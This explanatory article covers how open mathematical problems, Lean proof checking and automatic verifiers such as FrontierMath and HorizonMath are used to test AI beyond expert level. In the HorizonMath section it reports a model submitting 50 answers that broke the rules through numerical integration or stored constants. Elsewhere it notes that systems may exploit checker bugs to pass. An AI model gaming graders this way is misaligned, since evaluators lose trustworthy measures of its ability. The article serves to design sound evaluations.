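# Unsolved mathematical problems with machine-checked proofs as tests of AI ability beyond expert level

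## Unsolved problems and machine-checked proofs: the basic idea

Evaluators can use unsolved mathematical problems to test AI systems that may be better at mathematics than the evaluators themselves. They write each problem in a formal language and count it as solved only when a computer program has accepted a complete proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems this way on 68 conjectures (statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved).

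### Why ordinary tests run out

In most tests of AI ability, someone who knows the subject writes the questions and an answer key, and a system's score is the share of its answers that match the key. This works as long as some questions are too hard for the systems being tested. miniF2F, a collection of high-school-level problems written for proof-checking software, once separated strong systems from weak ones. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri et al., 2026) reports that by 2026 systems routinely solved more than 99% of it. Evaluators call such a test saturated, because a system that can barely solve the hardest problems now gets the same score as one that is ready for original research. The last few points reveal little either, since faults in the questions can account for them. In one set of 100 problems that *Formal Conjectures* describes, four were impossible to prove as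 written, so no system could score above 96%.

Writing harder questions stops working as a way to test AI systems once they match the experts who write the questions, because somebody has already answered any question that has an answer key. To measure ability beyond that level, an evaluator needs above-expert tasks, which are tasks that no human expert has completed. Matching expert performance cannot explain a success on such a task.

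Tests beyond expert level are hard to grade because someone who cannot solve a task usually cannot tell a correct solution from a fluent wrong one. In many fields the only way to find out is to wait, as with a forecast for 2050. Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, but checking research proofs written in ordinary prose takes a great deal of expert labour, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out. An AI system can also produce plausible proofs much faster than specialists can read them.

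### Hard to find, easy to check

A mathematical proof can take decades to find and minutes to check. The Erdős–Straus conjecture illustrates this difference on a small scale. It is the claim that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different unit fractions (fractions with 1 on top). For n = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

Trying values of n one at a time can never establish the conjecture, because there are infinitely many of them. A formula can cover infinitely many at once. Suppose n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Then m = (n + 1)/3 is a whole number, and

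4/n = 1/m + 1/n + 1/(mn).

The first and last terms on the right add up to 1/m + 1/(mn) = (n + 1)/(mn), which equals 3/n because n + 1 = 3m. Adding the middle term gives 4/n, which confirms the formula. Finding the formula takes some ingenuity, but checking it takes only school algebra. The formula settles a third of all cases.

Trybushnyi (2026), in *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets...*, reports that formulas of this type settle the conjecture for all but six of the 840 possible remainders when n is divided by 840, and that other researchers have verified it for every n up to 10^18. (The version in that paper does not require the three fractions to be different.) Neither result proves the conjecture, which remains open. Mathematicians have also tried to limit how many exceptions there could be, and the best limit, from 1970, stood for more than fifty years before Trybushnyi improved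 it.

A larger example is the 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Sós about how many links a network needs before it must contain every tree-shaped pattern of a given size. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found a proof in 2026, and Adamczewski and Bloom condense it into a single paragraph.

Checking a proof can still be difficult. Some proofs run to hundreds of pages, and prose proofs omit steps that their authors consider obvious. Readers must know the field well enough to fill in those steps, and they can miss mistakes there. But if the author writes out every step in a language with fixed rules, a computer can check the proof, and the evaluator no longer needs to be as good a mathematician as the system under test.

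### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which means that mathematicians can write both statements and proofs in it for a computer to check. The arithmetic for n = 5 makes a complete small example:

```lean
theorem four_fifths : (4 / 5 : ℚ) = 1 / 2 + 1 / 4 + 1 / 20 := by
  sorry
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim, here named `four_fifths`. The text between the first colon and `:=` is the formal statement, which specifies exactly what must be proved. The symbol ℚ stands for the rational numbers, or fractions. The proof belongs after `by`, but here the placeholder `sorry` takes its place. Lean still processes the file, with a warning, so an author can write the statement first and supply the proof later. Replacing `sorry` with `norm_num`, a ready-made command for arithmetic, completes this proof.

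A `sorry` marks a missing formal proof, but the statement may already have an informal one. For example, the *Formal Conjectures* page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, includes Fermat's Last Theorem among its sample statements ending in `sorry`, although mathematicians have known the theorem to be true since the 1990s. For an open problem, nobody has a proof, formal or informal, and the AI system's task is to replace the `sorry` with one. A test can also accept a proof of the negation, so that a false conjecture is still a fair task.

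Lean first translates a proof into a much simpler internal language. During this translation, commands called tactics, such as `norm_num`, each search for an argument and write it out as a long chain of elementary steps. The kernel, a small separate part of Lean, then checks whether each step obeys the rules and whether the chain as a whole proves the statement. The online guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives trustworthiness as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate. Because the kernel examines only the finished chain, the result doesn't depend on whether a tactic contains errors or whether the proof came from a professor, a student or a language model.

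Axioms are starting points for proofs, statements that Lean accepts without proof. According to the *Axioms* chapter of the language's manual, The Lean Language Reference, Lean supplies three and automatically tracks which axioms each proof depends on. The first, `propext`, makes two statements equal if they imply each other. `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` applies to objects built by sorting things into groups, and makes two things in the same group count as the same object.

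Lean can print the list of axioms that any theorem depends on. Reservoir shows this list for a formal disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and it contains only the three standard axioms. If the author had left a `sorry` anywhere in the supporting material, the list would also have included `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder. Lean's documentation describes `sorryAx` as able to prove anything. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore reject any submission that uses an axiom beyond the standard three.

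Mathlib, the main Lean library, contains many proved theorems and definitions of basic concepts such as prime numbers, graphs and limits, so people don't have to define these afresh for each proof. A large community of volunteers maintains it. Writing proofs in Lean is still slow. Bloom and Mehta (2021), in *On a density conjecture about unit fractions*, describe how they formalized Bloom's answer to a question of Erdős and Ronald Graham, which also concerns sums of unit fractions. The work lasted from January to July 2022 and produced 9,255 lines, not counting standard results that they had to add. One tedious part was proving inequalities that any trained mathematician would accept after a moment's thought. Readers who doubt the result can have a computer check the file again without repeating that work.

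### The Erdős–Straus conjecture, line by line

Paul Erdős (1913–1996), one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them on erdosproblems.com. By Epoch AI's count, the site held 1,217 problems in August 2026, of which 652 were open.

In a test, an open problem is a question with no known complete solution on the day the evaluator finalizes the test. All 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős met that condition in August 2026. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

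The Erdős–Straus conjecture is number 242 on the site and one of the 68. The version below follows Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 242*, with the type of every number written out:

```lean
theorem erdos_242 (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ (x : ℕ) (y : ℕ) (z : ℕ),
      1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces n as a natural number (ℕ), a whole number that is not negative, and assumes that n is greater than 2. The label `hn` is the name used for that assumption in a proof. Without the assumption, the claim would be false for n = 2, because three different unit fractions add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 2.

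In the second line, ∃ means "there exist" and refers to three natural numbers x, y and z. A proof can show that these numbers exist without giving a method for finding them.

The third line requires x to be at least 1, y to be larger than x, and z to be larger than y. The symbol ∧ means "and". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the first condition keeps 0 out of the denominators. The other two conditions make the three fractions different.

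The fourth line is the equation, and the meaning of the whole statement depends on the symbol ℚ. Bloom and Mehta, who needed the same label in their own theorem, explain that Lean discards the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so 1/n comes out as 0 whenever n is larger than 1. Without ℚ, the values x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 would satisfy the equation for every n from 5 upwards, since it would then read 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For n = 3 and n = 4, the values 1, 2 and 3 would work, giving 1 = 1 + 0 + 0. A beginner could prove that version, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof, but it would have nothing to do with the Erdős–Straus conjecture. Such a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended problem is called a misformalization.

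The last line holds the `sorry` that a successful system would replace, perhaps with ten lines and perhaps with a hundred thousand.

### What a passed test can answer

The example without ℚ shows that an accepted proof can mean less than it seems to. A passed test may settle three separate questions: whether the proof is valid, whether the statement is the intended one, and whether success shows the ability the evaluator cares about.

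Lean is strongest on validity. Epoch AI says in a footnote that Lean surely contains bugs, but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare and easy enough to spot. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead, and recommends extra precautions against the latter. An evaluator is wise to take those precautions with an AI system, because it may have learned in training to pass the check by any means that works.

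The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning, so a person has to. According to The Lean Language Reference, the kernel's check is meaningful only to someone who believes that the two correspond. Trybushnyi, who used AI to write the Lean version of his proof, restated his main theorems in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. Readers can compare this short file with the claims in the paper and rely on the kernel to check the rest. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect every reported solution to an open conjecture by hand, because the formal statement it settles may be faulty.

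Even when the proof is valid and the statement is the right one, people can disagree about what the success shows about ability. Somebody may have solved the problem long ago without the evaluator knowing. Of 17 problems that changed status in one fixed set of 100 "open" statements, *Formal Conjectures* lists three that the existing literature had already settled. An unsolved problem may also be easier than its reputation suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small change to a known method, missed by everyone, may solve even a famously difficult problem. Failure is also ambiguous, because a system may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. A score on such a test therefore measures a mixture of mathematical ability and skill at formalization.

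### What makes a test an early warning

An evaluator may care about mathematics for its own sake, or may want to know whether AI systems are approaching a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. An early warning is a test result meant to show that a dangerous ability is near.

The hardest requirement is that a test's scores rise before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose the ability will appear in two years and safeguards take six months to put in place. A test whose scores start to climb after one year leaves time to act. If the scores jump only in the month when the ability appears, the test may measure that ability very well and still be useless as a warning. There must also be some reason to think that what the test measures tends to come before the dangerous ability.

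Saturated tests fail this requirement because their scores have no room left to rise. Very hard tests can also fail it, because a system that almost completes a proof gets the same zero as one that is nowhere near a proof. Four of the five systems that Adamczewski and Bloom ran scored 0%.

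## Tests graded by a known answer or a checkable object

FrontierMath Erdős accepts only formal proofs, but evaluators already had two simpler ways to grade advanced mathematics by computer. A program can compare a system's final answer with the problem author's answer. When nobody knows the answer, a program can sometimes check whether a proposed object, such as a number, a network or a grid of symbols, has the required property. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, has built both kinds of test under the name FrontierMath.

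### Secret answers: FrontierMath Tiers 1–4

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a collection of several hundred problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, so no system could have read the solutions in training. Each needed an answer that a script could compare with a key, such as an exact whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The problems also had to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. None of the first six models Epoch AI tried solved more than 2% of the problems.

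Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the benchmark's first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student. Epoch AI added Tier 4, for research-level problems, in July 2025. It began with 50 problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI scored systems on the other 48. A system may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns none.

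Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in autumn 2025. A second run, through the model's web app, also scored 13%, and the two runs together solved eight different problems. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* reports that Google's "AI co-mathematician", which coordinates several AI agents, scored 48% in May, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on its own.

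FrontierMath's answer key proved much less reliable than its creators had thought. In 2024, a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole collection. Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private and count towards the score.

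A wrong answer key gives zero to a system that solves the problem correctly. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had wrong answers in the key, even a perfect solver would have scored only about 62% on the original 50. The ceiling was probably higher, since some of the faults may have been milder, but the early scores are likely to be too low. In October 2025 Epoch AI judged that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time, but some of the rest may have been out of reach only because the key was wrong. Part of the rise in scores between May and September 2026 therefore comes from repairing the test.

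In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 and called the tier saturated. Solving 40 of 41 problems gives 97.6%, so it seems one problem was left unsolved.

OpenAI also paid for the collection. It commissioned and owns the original 300 questions, and it had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, which allows a rough check for leaks. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the withheld ones. Leaked answers would have raised the first figure relative to the second, and the difference is not statistically significant with so few problems. There is no sign in these results that leaks raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but later models would need their own check.

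### What a correct final answer leaves out

A script that compares answers does not check the reasoning behind them. Suppose the task is to add up the first 1,000 odd numbers. The first few totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so a solver might guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and correctly answer 1,000,000 without proving anything. This kind of guess can also be wrong. When straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, one to five points give at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions inside it. The pattern suggests 32 regions for six points, but the maximum is 31. Only a proof shows that a pattern always holds. FrontierMath's reviewers tried to exclude problems that a solver could shortcut by guessing like this, but the script cannot detect a shortcut that they missed.

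A correct answer may also come largely from somebody else's work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's preliminary analysis that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The rules allow this, and finding the right paper is a research skill, but such help affects how the score should be interpreted. In Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent was the only system with a web search tool, and it solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

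Better reviewing could reduce both of these weaknesses, but the test still could not measure ability beyond expert level. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham writes that reasoning tests usually consist of plain-text tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. He considers this design obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of these properties. Evaluators who drop the requirement that human experts can do the tasks, but keep the easy grading, can use open problems whose solutions a program can check.

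### How a verifier works

A Latin square is a grid in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and each column, as in a sudoku without the boxes. Two Latin squares of the same size are orthogonal if, when one lies on top of the other, no pair of symbols occurs twice. Here are two of size 3, with the pairs they form on the right:

```
0 1 2      0 1 2      00 11 22
1 2 0      2 0 1      12 20 01
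2 0 1      1 2 0      21 02 10
```

All nine possible pairs appear, so the squares are orthogonal. Nobody knows whether three squares of size 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a public test built around such problems, including this one.

The verifier for this problem takes three 10-by-10 grids of digits. It checks that each grid is a Latin square, meaning that every row and every column contains each digit from 0 to 9. It then overlays each pair of grids and checks that all 100 ordered pairs of digits appear. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. Finding the grids by trial and error is infeasible, since there are about 10^37 Latin squares of size 10 and the task needs three that pass the overlay check with one another. Writing the verifier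 does not require knowing how to find the squares, or even whether they exist.

Other HorizonMath problems start from a published record that a system has to beat. One of them involves seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row starts at 0 and increases, and all the differences between numbers in the same row must be different across the whole table. A smaller case with two rows of three is

```
0 1 6
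0 3 7
```

where the six differences are 1, 5, 6, 3, 4 and 7. The aim is to keep the largest number in the table as small as possible. Each row of six numbers gives 15 differences, so seven rows give 105, and 105 different positive whole numbers cannot all be smaller than 105. The published record is 112. A submission must therefore reach 111 or less, and the verifier only has to subtract, compare and look for the largest entry.

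Most of the problems in HorizonMath are of another kind, in which a constant is known numerically but lacks an exact formula. One such constant, from a calculation in physics, is an integral with the value 1.77425... The verifier computes the value of a proposed formula and accepts it if it agrees with a reference value to 20 decimal digits, or to as many as the authors could confirm. GPT-5.4 Pro found

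Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Wang and colleagues report that it matches the reference to 140 digits.

HorizonMath has 103 open problems and ten solved ones that serve for calibration. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on these 113 problems. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13, of which seven were calibration problems and six were open. The six include all three open problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved. Specialists checked all six new results, of which four are formulas and two improve published bounds. Wang and colleagues had rated three of the six problems as likely to be solvable with known techniques, their easiest class of open problem, and the other three as needing significant new insight. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the problems in the class for major breakthroughs.

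### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI released the pilot of its own test of this kind, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in January 2026 with 14 problems, and expanded it to 50 in July. Wang and colleagues compiled their first list with AI agents and had human experts cut it down, whereas Epoch AI asked working mathematicians for problems from their own research. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI's launch post, gives the contributors' estimates of how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, which range from 2–4 to 50–100. The contributors also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving each problem, and their answers range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

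An editorial board then reviews each problem for its interest to mathematicians. Its members are Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, and Thomas Bloom, who also chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of notability and says that the board chose the lower tier when in doubt. The examples below come from the pilot.

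| Tier | Who would care about a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Specialists. The problem is at least ten years old and two independent teams have worked on it | Build networks that improve a bound in Ramsey theory |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if this were their typical output | Build a family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
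| Major advance | The typical number theorist or graph theorist would take note | Find a polynomial whose roots have a particular group of symmetries, called M23 |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know | Give a method for deciding whether a knot comes undone after a single crossing change |

Some of these tasks require a single object, such as the polynomial. Others require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test one by one. Epoch AI therefore has the system submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on a secret or at least unfamiliar "challenge set" of numbers. These numbers have no known constructions and are too large for a blind search to succeed, so an algorithm that handles all of them probably implements a general solution.

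Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, because the solution becomes public and any later system can look it up. The test therefore produces a record of which problems were solved, when, and how notable they were, rather than a percentage for ranking models. Epoch AI hopes that the fixed list will also supply a denominator for the successes that AI companies announce, since readers can learn little from an announced success unless they know how many comparable problems the system failed to solve. But Epoch AI has removed problems several times after publication, and since June 2026 its website has no longer displayed failed AI attempts, so the denominator is not entirely fixed.

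Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. Epoch AI keeps the verifiers private and sells access to anyone on the same terms, to help pay the mathematicians who write them. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor if a verifier accepts a solution. As of September 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Unlike Tiers 1–4, the Open Problems belong to Epoch AI alone. Wang and colleagues, who publish all their verifiers, object that outsiders must buy access to check a solution. However, anyone can email a solution to Epoch AI, which promises to try to check it.

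### The hypergraph problem

The first success came in March 2026, on a problem from Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The problem belongs to Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure can grow before some pattern becomes unavoidable. Here the structure is a hypergraph, a network in which one link may join any number of points, and the pattern is a selection of links such that more than n points each lie on exactly one selected link.

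A triangle avoids this pattern for n = 2. One side covers two corners once each, and two sides cover two corners once each and their shared corner twice. All three sides cover every corner twice. No selection of sides covers three corners exactly once each, so a hypergraph with three points is possible for n = 2. Brian's task was to construct hypergraphs that avoid the pattern and have as many points as possible, with every point in at least one link.

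In January, Epoch AI simply gave its pilot problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could solve easier variants with known solutions but made little progress on the open versions. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. Two months later, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution to Brian's problem from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. On the problem's page, Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, he calls the solution exciting and says he had wondered earlier whether the same approach might work.

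Epoch AI then tried other models, using its own software to run them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 (xhigh) and Claude Opus 4.6 (max) all solved the problem at least some of the time. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) takes this as evidence that the problem was at the edge of what that generation of models could do, and that GPT-5.4 Pro's success was not a fluke. That seems right, and the results also suggest that the problem was not very far beyond the models that had failed in January.

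In July, after the problem had been solved, Epoch AI removed it from the test because, in hindsight, it did not meet the minimum bar for notability. Its age may be part of the reason. The July rules require even a moderately interesting problem to be at least ten years old, and the paper by Brian and Paul Larson that Reservoir's *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* cites as background appeared in 2021. Anyone counting AI successes on the list now has to decide whether to include this one, which is the kind of argument Epoch AI had tried to avoid by rating the problem before any system solved it.

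Two solutions in August raised a different difficulty, which was how to assign credit when people and AI systems had worked together. They were the M23 polynomial from the table above and a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can confirm such a matrix by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, but this check doesn't show who found it. Epoch AI marked M23 as solved by humans because one of the solution's authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. A day later, it provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, based on a report that credited three people and Claude. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously.

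### Four limits of checkable objects

Adamczewski and Bloom give four reasons why they wanted formal proofs in FrontierMath Erdős instead. The most basic is that the great majority of open problems have no checkable object and call for a proof that something holds in every case. The Erdős–Straus conjecture about sums of three unit fractions is typical. A counterexample would be checkable in principle, since only finitely many denominators need checking for any one n, but if the conjecture is true there is no counterexample to find. Epoch AI excludes problems if mathematicians generally believe that the only checkable solution doesn't exist. Romik similarly points out that the format could accept a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but never a proof.

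The restriction also biases the test towards combinatorics, number theory and constructing mathematical objects. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at such problems, in which case success would not carry over to the rest of mathematics. Bloom says in the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that even solving every problem on the list would not make AI superhuman in every aspect of research.

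A pass can also fall short of proof. If three Latin squares pass the check for orthogonality, nothing remains to prove. But the formulas in HorizonMath are checked numerically, and two numbers can agree to many digits without being equal. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from one by less than a trillionth. A match to 20 digits is stricter than that and very unlikely to be a coincidence, but Wang and colleagues still call such formulas conjectures until someone proves them. For the integral above, they add a derivation, which the verifier did not require. Epoch AI's challenge sets have the same limitation, since an algorithm that works for every number tried might fail on the next one.

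Someone also has to write each verifier, and a mistake can make it accept answers it should reject. In HorizonMath, a system could compute the integral to 20 digits and return the result, which would pass the numerical check without any discovery. Wang and colleagues therefore forbid numerical integration, stored constants and similar devices, and use a language model to look for them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, submitted 50 answers that matched numerically but broke these rules, while the best model solved 13 problems legitimately. Grading these problems therefore still depends partly on the judgment of a language model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may miss a loophole or reject a legitimate answer.

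An overly strict verifier has the opposite fault of rejecting correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because it concluded that their verifiers would not accept correct solutions reliably enough. One concerned surfaces with many singular points, and the other was the knot problem that had served as the pilot's example of a breakthrough. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on problem variants with known solutions and has both people and AI models review the code. These precautions help less when a correct solution takes an unexpected form, and nobody can be sure what form the solution to an open problem will take.

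The last limit is that a task may have no solution. If three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of size 10 do not exist, every system will fail on that problem, and the verifier would reject even a correct proof that they do not exist. Sometimes the object exists but is too big to check. In 2026 Epoch AI dropped a problem about a counterexample in algebra because it was no longer confident enough that a small enough one existed. It asks contributors for problems that they think are at least 80% likely to be solvable, though many gave figures between 50% and 80% and were very unsure of them. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems are unsolvable as stated.

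By that estimate, between 5 and 20 problems on a list of 50 can never be solved by submitting an object, so the highest possible score is somewhere between 30 and 45. Litt concludes that nobody will ever know when the test is saturated. Epoch AI replies that successes are still meaningful, and that failure on every problem in a tier is also informative if the tier is large enough. It will also credit a proof that the desired object does not exist, if an AI system produced most of the proof and the mathematical community accepts it. This allows the individual problem to be scored correctly, but it requires the slow human checking that the verifiers were meant to replace. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this because its checker also accepts a proof of the negation.

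### The case for leaving out formal proof

One clear advantage of verifiers is that they require no formalization. A system that finds the M23 polynomial only has to print its coefficients, whereas a score on a Lean-based test also depends on skill at formalization. Bloom argues for Open Problems on these grounds. He writes that in many areas, turning an argument into a formal proof is much harder than finding an intuitive path that seems to work, and he wanted to see what AI systems could do without that burden.

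Epoch AI had other reasons for avoiding Lean in January. Lean lacks the basic definitions for many fields. Even when a problem can be stated in Lean, the ideas needed to solve it may be missing, and nobody can predict how much work it would take to add them until the solution is known. Epoch AI also worried that Lean, as a young system, contained obscure bugs that an AI system might exploit. By September, Epoch AI had published its own Lean-based test, though it had not abandoned the earlier one. Wang and colleagues also name Lean as a possible way to extend HorizonMath to problems that need a proof.

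Both designs face the risk that people will solve a problem while the evaluators are still at work. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) presents a new collection of open problems in algebraic combinatorics and reports that other researchers solved two of them while the paper was in preparation.

Bloom considers the two kinds of test complementary, but comparing their results requires care because the tests differ in two ways. If a system solves many of Epoch AI's Open Problems and almost none of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, it may be good at mathematics but poor at Lean, or good at finding objects but poor at proving general statements. A prose proof of one of the Erdős conjectures would help distinguish these explanations, but no verifier could check it.

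## Choosing which open problems to use

A mathematical problem can stay open because many experts have tried it and failed, or because hardly anyone has tried. A list of unsolved problems does not show which, and both kinds count as above-expert tasks. But an AI system that solves a neglected problem may only have done what a specialist could have done in an afternoon. To measure ability beyond expert level, an evaluator has to find problems that experts have worked hard on without success.

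### Hard, neglected or already solved

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is part of FrontierMath Erdős, is open because it is hard. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have proved that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Partial results like this are good evidence that a problem is hard, because people usually obtain them while trying to solve the whole problem.

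Many of Erdős's other questions have no such history. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered problems through them and his letters. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* notes that a solution to one of the more obscure problems is rarely worth submitting to a journal and often goes unnoticed. Few mathematicians had a reason to spend weeks on such a problem, and anyone who solved one in passing might not have known that Erdős had asked it.

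The label "open" on Bloom's website means roughly that somebody searched for a published solution and did not find one, so a problem with that label may already have been solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought problem #339 looked too easy to still be open, and ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then searched more widely. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they list ten problems that the website listed as open despite published solutions. At the end of October the site still listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

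Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who later obtained the hypergraph solution, also mistook a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced an AI proof for #333, a problem about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed this was the first time a language model had, entirely by itself, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

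Problem #397 turned out to be Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives it as an example of a problem that AI systems proved in January 2026 although a solution already existed. The people who set the test had a solution and expected some talented teenagers to find one within hours.

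Problem #728 is a better case. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem for which an AI system received full credit. In early January 2026, Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro to find the argument and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, to produce a Lean proof. Nobody has found an earlier solution.

The problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. The goal is to find how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and neither a nor b is too close to n. For n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, the excess is 2, and n! × 2! = 7,257,600 is 12 times a! × b! = 604,800. The AI proof shows that the excess can be close to any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

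The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so k is the excess. The condition is then that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) must divide C(2m, m). In the example, m is 5 and k is 2, and 21 divides 252. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In base 2, 5 is 101, and adding 101 to itself produces two carries, so 2 divides 252 exactly twice.

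A value of m works if doubling it produces many carries in every small prime base, and if no unusually high power of a small prime divides any of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k. Counting the values that fail either condition shows that, when M is large, they don't include every number from M to 2M, so at least one number in that range works.

Specialists already knew these methods. Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who had used Kummer's theorem, and the idea that digits behave as if they were random, to answer a related question for a fixed k. In the AI proof, k grows with n. By the end of January, Pomerance had extended his own work to reach similar results, and two more Erdős problems, #729 and #401, had been solved with modified versions of the AI argument. Pomerance had the advantage of knowing that such a result was true, but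 #728 still seems to have been open mainly because nobody with the right tools had looked at it. Liu calls it open but minor.

### Why a count of successes gives no solve rate

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and volunteers helped to maintain it. Its last data are from June 30, 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts the problems in each of the register's categories.

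| Kind of contribution | Problems | What the category means |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | No significant human involvement, and nobody has found comparable earlier work |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement, but comparable earlier work turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement, and people knew of comparable work beforehand |
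| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI helped to look for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | Formalization of a proof or result |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped to rewrite or explain a proof |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

Adding up the rows does not give the number of solved problems, because one problem can appear in several rows and the register includes partial, incorrect and unverified results. The count for AI alone is provisional, because an entry moves out of that row when somebody finds an older paper. Comparable work already existed for 61 of the 118 entries in the first three rows, where people contributed little.

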